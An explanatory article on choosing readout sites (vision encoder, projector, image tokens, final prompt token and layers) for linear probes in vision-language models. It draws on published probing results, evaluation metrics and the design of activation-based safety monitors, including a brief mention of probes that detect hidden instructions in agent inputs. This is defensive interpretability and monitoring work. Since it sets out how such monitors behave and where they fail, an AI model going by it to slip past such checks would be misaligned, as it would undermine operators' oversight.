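# Where to Read a Vision-Language Model: Choosing Components, Token Positions and Layers for Probes

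## The parts of a vision-language model and where a probe can read them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that most open models share. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model (called the language decoder here) processes them together with the text and produces the answer. Each part computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these activations to predict something about the request or the coming answer, for instance whether the request breaks a policy or whether the answer will mention an object that is not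 in the picture.

Probes are appealing in practice because they let a monitor enforce a policy using activations the model already computes, before any text reaches the user. Google built such a monitor for text-only models, *AASE* (2026), with probes for harmful content, instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and company policies. The probe itself adds 0.002 ms. A full check takes 19 to 92 ms depending on the model, compared with 306 ms for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model from Meta.

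### From pixels to the first generated token

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B receives a street photograph and the question "What color is the traffic light?" This open model from 2023 is still a common test subject because of its plain design. Its vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts the 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives the 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches listed in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). In the encoder's transformer layers, every patch exchanges information with every other, so the vector for a patch of sky can end up containing information about the traffic light. The encoder outputs M vectors, u₁ to u_M, each of width d_I. Here M is 576 and d_I is 1,024.

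The projector, a two-layer network in this model, converts each of these into a vector of width d, the width the decoder works in (4,096). Each projected vector occupies one position in the decoder's sequence, as a piece of a word does, and that position is called an image token. The question becomes N text tokens, each with a vector of width d. If N is 24, counting the formatting around the question, the image and text tokens joined end to end give the decoder an input of M + N = 600 vectors. This notation follows *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), which predicts hallucinations from activations.

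The decoder has L layers, 32 in this model. Each takes M + N vectors and returns M + N new ones of the same width. The vector at position k after layer l is called a hidden state, written h(k, l). After the last layer, the decoder uses only h(M+N, L), the hidden state at the final prompt token, to score every entry in its vocabulary and pick the first generated token, perhaps "Red". The single forward pass up to this point is the prefill. For each further token, the decoder runs again with the token it just generated added to the sequence.

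| Stage | Shape | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 24 text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder output | M × d_I | 576 × 1,024 |
| Projector output | M × d | 576 × 4,096 |
| Text embeddings | N × d | 24 × 4,096 |
| Decoder input | (M + N) × d | 600 × 4,096 |
| Hidden states, all decoder layers | L × (M + N) × d | 32 × 600 × 4,096 |
| Final prompt token, one layer | d | 4,096 |

In models that merge image patches, the M in M + N is the count after the merger. For example, InternVL3.5-14B starts from a 32 × 32 grid and compresses each 2 × 2 block into one vector, which leaves 256 image tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

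### Causal attention

In each decoder layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position k, the layer computes a weight for every position that k may draw on. These weights sum to one, and the layer uses them to mix information from those positions into the vector at k. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

The decoder writes from left to right, so a mask gives every position after k an attention weight of zero when the model computes the state at k. Position k can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes this as a constraint that holds throughout the sequence, and it also holds at every layer. If every state h(j, l−1) depends only on inputs 1 to j, then h(k, l) depends only on inputs 1 to k, because it mixes only states with j ≤ k.

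Position 300 in the example is a patch near the middle of the photograph. The vector that enters there may already contain information from the whole image, since the vision encoder has no causal mask. But when all image tokens precede the user's text (image-first order), no image token can reflect the question, because the words "traffic light" come after position 576. Position 600, the final prompt token, can draw on the whole prompt. *RI-Prune* gives the usual order as system prompt, images, question. In that order, the image tokens can still attend to the system prompt, including any policy text an operator puts there.

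### Four families of readout site

A readout site is the combination of component, token position and layer from which a probe takes its input. Most of the options fall into four families:

- the vision encoder, with M vectors of width d_I after any encoder layer, before any text enters;
- the projector, with one set of vectors of width d;
- the image tokens inside the language decoder, h(k, l) for k up to M, at any of L layers;
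- the final prompt token, h(M+N, l), again at any of L layers.

A probe can also read the text tokens in between, as *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) does when it combines hidden states over the whole question. Even in the small example, one prefill yields 32 × 600 = 19,200 hidden states in the decoder alone, so experimenters have to sample. Kogilathota and colleagues skip the projector and read the decoder at the last image token and the final prompt token, each at five depths (the first layer, then a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way up). Theodoridis and colleagues read every layer of all three components, but in models with under 4 billion parameters.

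Some models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, depart from this scheme by keeping the image features out of the decoder's sequence. Extra cross-attention layers let the text positions draw on the image features directly. The text supplies the queries, and the image supplies the keys that the queries are matched against and the values that the layer copies across. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts this design with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which put image features into the prompt as extra tokens. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer.

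The term "image token" can mean different things in different models. Kogilathota and colleagues list an image-token result for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision beside those of seven other VLMs, although Llama's decoder has no sequence of projected image vectors to read. The result may come from a placeholder that marks where the image belongs. In any case, it doesn't come from the kind of vector that LLaVA has at position 576, so comparing image-token results across the eight models mixes different kinds of vectors.

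Other models depart from the usual design in smaller ways. Qwen3-VL adds further image features to the hidden states of its first three decoder layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B uses full attention in only 6 of its 24 decoder layers and linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, in the other 18. This is one reason to distrust a layer number or fraction of depth taken from another model.

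### The linear probe

A linear probe computes one number from one vector:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of d weights, w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and sums the products, and b is a constant offset. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and s increases as h lies further along it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Theodoridis and colleagues trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it in 2016 to track how separable the classes become across the layers of an image classifier.

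To train one, a developer collects inputs with labels (1 for a policy violation, 0 for a harmless request), runs each through the VLM once, and saves the vector at the chosen readout site. The developer then fits w and b to the saved vectors and tests the result on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The VLM stays frozen: its weights do not change at any step, and its answers are the same with or without the probe. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, fit their probes by ridge regression, which picks the w and b that minimize

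Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The second term penalizes large weights; they set λ to 10. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can match its training labels perfectly and learn nothing general. Not every probe is linear. Kogilathota and colleagues use a small neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which can draw curved boundaries that a linear probe cannot, so a gap between their numbers and someone else's may come from the probe as well as from the site.

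The probe takes one vector and an image supplies hundreds. Mean pooling reduces them to one by averaging:

ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M) / M

A linear probe's score on the average patch vector ū equals the average of its scores on the individual patches, because w·ū + b = (1/M) Σᵢ (w·uᵢ + b). A traffic light that covers 6 of 576 patches therefore affects about 1% of the terms in that average, unless the encoder has mixed its features into other patches. The alternative is to read a single position, which relies on the network having gathered the relevant information there.

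### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Suppose a probe gives these scores to six requests, of which three break a policy.

| Request | Breaks the policy? | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.1 |
| B | yes | 1.3 |
| C | no | 0.4 |
| D | yes | −0.2 |
| E | no | −0.9 |
| F | no | −1.6 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one violation and one harmless request. A and B each outscore C, E and F, while D outscores E and F but not C. This puts 8 of the 9 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score or changing b does not affect it.

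A working monitor also needs a threshold, so false alarms matter. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of violations the probe catches when its threshold flags a set share of harmless requests. In the toy set, a threshold of 1 catches A and B with no false alarms, a recall of 67%. A threshold of −0.5 catches all three violations but also flags C, one of the three harmless requests.

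Evaluations often fix the false-positive rate at 5%. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for harmless requests in a held-out calibration set, and flag anything that scores at or above it. The actual rate drifts from the target on new data, and in their tests on unseen images it ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%.

The same probe can look much better on one measure than on the other. In one of those tests, on Qwen3-VL-8B and a benchmark of everyday situations called MSSBench, the AUROC was 0.899, but the probe caught 29.9% of the unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high if most traffic is harmless, because it means 50,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

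The same applies to AASE's results. Its policy probes reach an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on three company policies, which is an impressive ranking result, but AUROC on familiar data doesn't show how often a probe will wrongly block unfamiliar requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation classifiers, including some trained on matched pairs of examples (AASE also trains on contrasting pairs). It found that a threshold catching 95% of the positives in their own corpus wrongly blocked 79.6% to 100% of XSTest, a test of overblocking built around harmless requests that sound dangerous.

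### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a label can be decoded from a vector, but not that the model uses the information. In the traffic light example, the hidden states at the image tokens might separate red from green while the decoder still outputs "Green".

Models often seem to encode the right answer but still give a wrong one. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of an object, then probed the image tokens for the right answer whenever the model got it wrong. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can also succeed by using spurious cues, they derive lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the object is made more or less visible.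 An intervention gives some independent support. When they increased attention to the object's region, the models corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. Theodoridis and colleagues found the same pattern in driving scenes and call it cognitive failure.

A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent either, because the information may be encoded in a form that no single direction captures. Theodoridis and colleagues specify that "not encoded" in their paper means not linearly encoded.

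These problems don't rule out a monitor, which only needs a vector that separates the labels, whether or not the decoder acts on that vector. The developer's choice of training labels does matter. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, found that a linear readout of the final prompt token predicts the model's own safety verdicts, including the wrong ones. A developer who trains a probe on those verdicts because they are cheaper to collect than human labels gets a monitor that repeats the model's mistakes.

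## The vision encoder and the projector

The vision encoder runs before any text enters the model, so a probe there can flag an image before the decoder starts. Its score also stays the same however the user words the request. This is useful when the label is a property of the image, such as whether a weapon is visible, but a problem when the label depends on what the user asks.

### Summary vectors, averages and regions

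Some encoders add a [CLS] token (for "classification") to the patches, and its vector summarizes the whole image. Researchers who study vision encoders on their own often probe this vector, alone or joined to the average of the patch vectors. VLMs often lack this token. Of the models Theodoridis and colleagues tested, only InternVL3.5 has one, and it drops the vector before the projector. A probe can still use the vector to classify images, but its accuracy doesn't measure what the decoder receives.

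The usual substitute is the mean of the patch vectors, which preserves much of what is in the picture and loses most of where it is. Suppose a direction w gives high scores to pedestrian patches and scores near zero elsewhere. A pedestrian on the left and the same pedestrian on the right then produce the same average score, unless the patch vectors also encode their own position. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also use region pooling. They average the left and right parts of the image separately and join the results into one vector of twice the width:

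v_sp = [v_left, v_right]

A linear probe on v_sp has separate weights for each side. If the weights are w for the left part and −w for the right, the score is positive for a pedestrian on the left and negative for one on the right. So when a probe on the plain average fails, the information may still be in the arrangement of the patches.

Depth within the encoder matters too. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether the average patch vector contains knowledge about objects as well as visible features. They collected images of 708 kinds of object with a typical color, converted them to grayscale, evened out the brightness, and trained probes to predict which of ten colors each object normally has. They tested each probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common color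 would score 14%. On DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, probes on the best layer reached 41.8% in the smallest version and 48.0% in the largest. With the original colors, the figures were 71.1% and 80.6%.

In most of the five encoders compared, accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers, and in three it fell somewhat near the end. The last encoder layer is therefore a poor default if a developer can test several layers.

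### Projector designs

*LatentLens* (2026) lists the usual projector designs: a linear layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small feed-forward network) and an attention-based module. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared three models whose projectors compress the image by different amounts.

| Model | Projector | Input | Output | Projector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
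| LLaVA, 7B | MLP, one patch at a time | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | MLP that merges four neighboring patches | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 45 million |
| Idefics2, 8B | attention-based, fixed number of outputs | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 743 million |

LLaVA's projector produces four times as many numbers as it receives, so its dimensions don't force it to lose information. Qwen2.5-VL's projector produces about 30% fewer numbers than it receives, and Idefics2's about 60% fewer. Recent models commonly merge four patches into one, which makes the smallest region a probe can single out after the projector four times as large.

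Ovis2.5 has an unusual projector that stores a learned table of visual embeddings, like the table a language model uses for its text vocabulary. For each encoder vector, it computes a probability πⱼ for every entry eⱼ in the table and outputs the weighted sum Σⱼ πⱼeⱼ. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this is mathematically an MLP with a very wide hidden layer and a softmax activation. The projector has 436 million of the model's 2.6 billion parameters because the table is large. For a probe, the output has the same form as any other projector's, with one vector at each position.

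Qwen3-VL has several projectors. The 2B version passes features from encoder layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 through separate projectors. The layer 24 features become the image tokens, and the other three sets enter later, inside the decoder. A probe that reads only the layer 24 projector's output therefore misses those three sets.

It is unclear how much this multi-level injection, called DeepStack, changes where a probe should read. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) probed for 11 human-rated attributes of photographs, such as lighting and color harmony. They averaged the hidden states within each layer, separately for the encoder patches, the image tokens and the text tokens. In Gemma 3, which passes only the final encoder output to its decoder, the text tokens became better predictors of a photograph's content from the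 early to the middle decoder layers. In Qwen3-VL, the image and text tokens performed about equally well throughout.

Ryu and Yanaka suggest that DeepStack lets Qwen3-VL do more of this work in the encoder, but the two model families differ in many ways besides the projector. Ovis2.5 also projects only the final encoder layer, and its encoder gave the best probe results of all the models in the driving-scene study.

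### The driving-scene study

Theodoridis and colleagues set out to find where small VLMs lose the visual information a driving system needs. Using the driving simulator CARLA, they made sets of images that differ in one concept. They covered four concepts, with two versions of each:

- presence: whether a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, is in the scene;
- count: how many pedestrians, or barrels, there are, from zero to four;
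- spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on;
- orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is moving left or right.

The objects appear at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 meters, except the roadside pedestrian, which starts at 10. Each class has 500 images at each distance, split into 400 for training, 50 for choosing settings and 50 for testing. The test images come from a simulated town not used in training. The six models are Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, two training stages of VST-3B (tuned for spatial reasoning) and DriveFusionQA (tuned for driving).

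The researchers rescaled each dimension of the activations to the same spread, then trained a separate linear probe for every layer and distance. In the encoder and at the projector, they used the average patch vector, and they also used the region-pooled vector for the spatial and orientation tasks. In the decoder, they joined the average image token to the final prompt token, so the probe's input could include information from the question.

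To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they corrected accuracy for chance:

a′ = (a_o − a_c) / (1 − a_c)

Here a_o is the observed accuracy and a_c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 20% for the counting tasks and 50% for the rest. Values below zero count as zero. A corrected accuracy of 76% on a two-class task means that the probe got 88% of the images right.

The next table gives uncorrected accuracy in percent for two of the models at the shortest distance. The encoder column comes from the average patch vector at the last encoder layer, and the decoder column from the final prompt token at the last decoder layer.

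| Task | Qwen3-VL-2B: encoder | decoder | model's answer | InternVL3.5-2B: encoder | decoder | model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| Barrel present | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Pedestrian count | 74.4 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 61.3 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Barrel count | 87.0 | 97.6 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 74.2 |
| Truck's blinker | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
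| Pedestrian's side | 73.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Bicycle's direction | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50.0 |

Probes for an object's **presence** start at chance in the encoder's first layers and come close to perfect in its middle-to-late layers for objects up to 20 meters away. Accuracy is lower from 30 meters on. At 30 meters, a pedestrian covers about 49 × 92 pixels of a 1,920 × 1,080 image and a barrel about 34 × 43. Accuracy partly recovers in the decoder. For a pedestrian at 50 meters in Ovis2.5, corrected accuracy rises by 32% between the first and last decoder layers.

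**Count** is only partly readable in the encoder and becomes more readable in the middle of the decoder. In Ovis2.5, with pedestrians at 10 meters, corrected accuracy rises from 67.6% at decoder layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16.

For **spatial relationship**, the plain average can be misleading. On the blinkers, the average-pooled encoder probe stays near zero after correction, and accuracy then jumps from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers in the middle of the decoder. With region pooling, however, the encoder probe already reaches about 85% at 5 meters for Ovis2.5 and about 73% for Qwen3-VL. The encoder therefore preserves the arrangement, and averaging the patches removes it. At 20 meters and beyond, the encoder retains too little for the decoder to recover. The side of the road is easier to read because a pedestrian is much larger than a blinker, and region pooling makes the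 probe almost perfect at short distances.

Orientation is the weakest concept. A pedestrian's direction is not readable from the plain average at any layer of any model. Region pooling recovers some of it in the middle encoder layers at 5 meters, most clearly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but the signal fades in later layers. The direction of bicycles, which are larger, is easier to read at short range. Developers probing for orientation would do best with region-pooled encoder features, because the decoder doesn't turn the spatial arrangement into a form that a linear probe can use.

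These figures are probably better than a deployed probe would achieve. Each probe handled one known distance, but a monitor on real traffic would have to handle all distances at once. The two-class test sets contain only 100 images, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is on average about 8 points below the observed accuracy. The overall pattern holds even at those lower values.

The researchers also checked whether the probes had learned the intended concepts. They compared the probes' weight vectors at the last layer and found that probes for two tasks about the same concept usually had more similar weights than probes for different concepts. Between orientation tasks, the similarity was at most 0.20, where 1 means the same direction. They also tested the probes for pedestrian presence and count on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for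 presence (168 images) and 62% to 90% for count (52 images).

In a third, causal check, the researchers added or subtracted a probe's direction in a model's decoder while the model described an image. For presence, the description changed as intended in at least 94% of usable cases. Results for counting were more mixed, and DriveFusionQA changed its pedestrian count in 3 of 38 cases. These rates are generous because a case counted as a success if any of five edit strengths worked. The researchers edited only the decoder, so the results provide no evidence that the model uses the directions found in the encoder.

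Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish cognitive from perceptual failure. In a cognitive failure, the model answers incorrectly even though a probe can read the information. In a perceptual failure, the information is not linearly encoded at the last layer, and both the model and the probe do badly, as with a pedestrian's direction. Blinkers are a clear case of cognitive failure. InternVL3.5 answers the question about them at chance (50.0%), while a probe on the final prompt token reaches 99.9%.

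In many cases, a simple classifier on the model's output scores could nearly close that gap, so some of it may come from near-synonyms that split the probability of the right answer. The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on 800 labeled images for this task, while the model had only the question.

### Does the projector lose information?

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the projector directly. For each image they found the k most similar images before projection and again after it, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists:

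R = |N_before ∩ N_after| / k

The neighbor overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 but only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the projector lost information. If the projector were a linear map p = Au, where A has linearly independent columns, it could stretch some directions and shrink others, so that different images became neighbors. But u could still be recovered exactly from p, and every linear probe on u would have an equivalent on p that gives the same scores.

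Their retrieval test supports this reading for Qwen2.5-VL. They searched a collection of bird photographs for images of the same species and measured how often at least one appeared in the first five results. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 11.7% before projection to 26.4% after it. The projector computes its output from the encoder's vectors alone, so it cannot add information about the image, and the improvement must come from a change in the information's form. The rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. These drops could reflect lost information, a less convenient form, or both.

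Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the projected ones. Patches with large reconstruction errors often coincided with the parts of an image that a model got wrong. In one case, LLaVA misread a number whose patches were among the hardest to reconstruct. These results are better evidence of loss than the neighbor test, although a failed reconstruction only shows that this network could not recover the features. Li and colleagues caution that part of what they call information loss may be a difference in representation.

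The choice of readout site depends on whether a probe gets worse from one site to another. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the average vector after the encoder, after the projector and at the decoder's output. The next table shows the probes' accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Encoder | Projector | Decoder output | Model's answer |
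|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting, 1 to 4 objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Probe accuracy falls by one to five points after the projector in recognition and does not fall in the other two tasks. The large drop for breeds and species comes later. Chandhok and colleagues attribute it to the joint training of projector and decoder, and note that only 0.17% of LLaVA's tuning data concerns dog breeds. A larger decoder reduces the drop but does not remove it. In the related model LLaVA-NeXT, dog-breed probe accuracy at the decoder output rises from 37.5% with a 7B decoder to 51.3% with a 34B one, while accuracy at the encoder stays around 90%.

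Some of the drop may also come from the pooling. Chandhok and colleagues averaged over all the decoder's output positions, both image and text, which can hide a signal present at only one of them. Theodoridis and colleagues read the final prompt token separately and found that counting improves in the decoder, the opposite of what this table shows. They also used newer models, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the pooling or the models explain the difference.

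The same caution applies to the last row. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder causes poor spatial understanding, but they averaged over the whole image. The blinker results show that an encoder can retain left-right information in a form that such averaging hides.

Their robustness test gives a small reason to prefer the encoder over the projector. They added noise, blur or snow to the Pascal VOC images. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder probe lost 6.0 points, the projector probe 6.5 and the decoder probe 3.3. They call the projector the least robust of the three, but it lost only half a point more than the encoder. The encoder probe was still the most accurate on the damaged images (90.8%). In another test, on LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the original background with black raised the encoder probe's score from 77.5% to 88.3%. This suggests that a probe for a particular object would do better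 on an average over the object's region than on an average over the whole image.

Training a VLM can also move information between encoder and projector. Chen and colleagues compared encoders before and after VLM training and found that, in some models, object and color information became harder to read from the encoder but was readable again after the projector or in the decoder's image tokens. A probe trained on the original encoder may therefore not work on the version inside the VLM.

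To test a given model, a developer can use the setup in *Seeing Before Answering* (2026), which passes the features of any encoder layer through the projector and compares their average before and after projection. The paper uses measures of diversity and of alignment with the questions, but the same comparison works with a labeled probe. An MLP projector is nonlinear, so projecting the features and then averaging them gives a different result from averaging first.

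### Encoder probes and the model's own answers

A good probe on the vision encoder sometimes outperforms the full model. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) tests this with Bongard problems, which give the solver six images that follow a hidden rule and six that break it, then ask whether a new image follows the rule. The probe needs no training across problems. It averages the encoder's patch vectors for each image, then averages the image vectors in each group to get two prototypes, c_P and c_N. It assigns the new image to the group whose prototype has the higher cosine similarity to it. The paper calls the resulting accuracy the linear separability ceiling.

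Most of the VLMs tested did not reliably answer better than a probe on their own vision encoder. Phi-3.5-vision answered 59.0% of the problems in one dataset correctly when images and text alternated in the prompt, while the probe on its encoder got 84.0%. Training small additions to the decoder alone raised the model's accuracy to 92.4%, and to 89.6% with a prompt layout it had not trained on. Training only the projector gave 90.2% with the training layout and 73.8% with the new one. The encoder had supplied enough information, and the bottleneck was in how the decoder used it.

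A capable decoder can exceed this ceiling, however. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 93.6% correctly, against 86.8% for its encoder probe. The same kind of probe on its last decoder layer reached only 74.8%, so the model seems to solve these problems in a way that a comparison of averages doesn't capture. For Pixtral 12B, probe accuracy rose from 76.0% at the encoder to 88.0% at the end of the decoder. A later readout site can therefore be better or worse on the same task.

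Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked at cases where the image hardly affects the answer. He blurred the part of an image most relevant to the question and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved:

VSI = KL(f(·|x, q) ‖ f(·|x_σ, q))

Here x is the image, x_σ the blurred version, q the question and f the model's distribution over next tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the samples scored below 0.05. Zhang took 83 of these samples, chosen by their score on Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed each model's top answer in only 2% to 11% of the samples.

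The gap of more than 65 points that Zhang reports on every model overstates the difference between these figures, because guessing would give the probe 50%, while a model that ignored the image would change its answer 0% of the time. The selection also favors a low rate of change, since it uses samples where Qwen3-VL-8B hardly reacted to the blur. And a probe can detect blur without identifying what it hides. Still, the result shows that a visible change can register in the encoder and have almost no effect on the output, which is a reason to read the encoder directly when a monitor has to detect what is in the image.

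### A probe derived from the decoder

All of these methods need labeled images or examples. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) instead derive a linear probe from how the decoder's answer to a fixed question would change if the image features changed slightly. They read the features after the projector, at the decoder's input.

The method starts with a question such as "Is the car yellow?" and a few images in which a mask marks the object. Let v̂ be the average image token over the masked region and h the hidden state from which the decoder predicts its answer. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to v̂, so it describes how a small change in the features changes h. The researchers average J over the images, and also compute the mean feature vector v̂₀. The decoder scores each possible answer t by multiplying h with a vector w_t. Replacing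 the decoder by its linear approximation gives

z_t = w_tᵀ J (v̂ − v̂₀)

The scores leave out the constant term because it favored common words and the answers in the sample images. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two scores is an ordinary linear probe with the weights Jᵀ(w_yes − w_no). Computing the probe takes one backward pass per answer and image, about 0.37 seconds per image on an older graphics card. After that, applying it takes no more computation than any other linear probe.

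De Senneville and colleagues compared it on Qwen3-VL-4B with a standard ridge-regression probe, using 16 images for each concept. Accuracy is in percent.

| Task | Trained probe | Decoder-as-a-Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, 570 attributes | 69.6 | 73.7 | 83.0 |
| Color | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
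| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 |

With so few examples, the trained probe mostly picks up the identity of the object, which dominates the features. The question directs the derived probe to the right attribute. The derived probe also works for answers that were not among its sample images, and it identified 51.2% of colors correctly in a test with 27 unseen colors. The researchers also edited the image tokens along each probe's color direction. The model then named the intended color 83.5% of the time with the derived probe and 26.0% with the trained one, so the derived directions are much closer to what the decoder uses.

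That closeness is also a weakness for a monitor, because the derived probe approximates the model's answer, including its mistakes. On object names, the trained probe beats both the derived probe and the model. The approximation is also loose, agreeing with the model on 76.0% of the yes-or-no questions. The method can work without labels, but accuracy on those questions fell from 73.7% to 66.7% when the sample images were random, so a developer still has to find some positive examples for a rare attribute. The method is most useful for a first version of a probe, before there are enough labels to train one.

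### Image labels and request labels

Probing the encoder or the projector is enough when the image alone determines the label and the probe preserves the relevant detail. Examples include whether a picture contains a pedestrian, a known logo or a certain kind of object. For a small object or a spatial relation, the developer should pool over regions and test the middle encoder layers. Probes still predict some image-determined labels better from the decoder, as they did for the counts and the blinkers in the driving scenes.

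A probe on the vision encoder or projector cannot work when the label depends on the text of the request. For example, the same photograph of a kitchen knife might arrive once with a question about sharpening it and once with a question about hurting someone. If neither the encoder nor the projector receives text, both requests produce exactly the same vectors and therefore the same score. In a test set where every image appears once with a harmless request and once with a violation, each score occurs equally often in both classes, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any probe at any encoder layer. An AUROC above 0.5 on a benchmark for such labels means that the images alone reveal something about the label.

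Hallucination depends partly on the image and partly on the question. Some images tend to cause mistakes with almost any question, so an encoder probe like the one Kogilathota and colleagues trained may predict hallucination better than chance without access to the question.

When the possible requests are few and known in advance, building a separate probe for each gets around the limit. The Bongard test does this by making new prototypes for every problem, and Decoder-as-a-Probe by computing new weights for every question. Ryu and Yanaka fit a separate linear model for each person from 10 or 100 rated images, since the score someone gives a photograph depends on the person as well as the picture. An operator with five fixed questions about uploaded images could run five encoder probes. But when users write their own requests, the probe has to read a position that comes after the text.

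## Image tokens inside the language decoder

In the decoder, each image token can attend to earlier positions, so a probe there can use the results of dozens of layers that an encoder probe cannot access. But when the image comes before the request, a decoder probe has the same main limitation as an encoder probe, which is that its score does not change with the request.

### Why the request cannot reach an image token

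This follows from the causal mask, which makes every hidden state, at every layer, depend only on its own and earlier positions. Even for the last image token, those positions contain only the system prompt and the image. The extra image features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first three layers don't change this, because they also come from the image alone.

The limit applies to any function of the image tokens. A nonlinear probe, a better pooling rule or a probe that reads all layers at once still gives the same score to two requests about the same image.

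Zhang and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller open model. They replaced each request with neutral filler or another request, padded to the same length, and no image-token state changed. When they put the request before the image, states in the deep layers changed by up to 155.7. That number depends on the scale of the activations, so it doesn't measure how useful the request is to a probe, but it shows that the test can detect an effect. They also paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request. Probes on the average image token scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at all four depths they tried, in both models.

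The equal lengths matter because, in an earlier run without padding, removing the request changed Qwen3-VL's image tokens by up to 4.98 in the deepest layer read, as if the request had reached them. Filler text of a different length, with no request in it, had a similar effect. Both changes came from rounding, since the model computes in a 16-bit format and a longer sequence changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same test had also exposed a bug in the extraction code, which had saved states under the wrong images. Anyone who extracts hidden states can use this test to check their own code.

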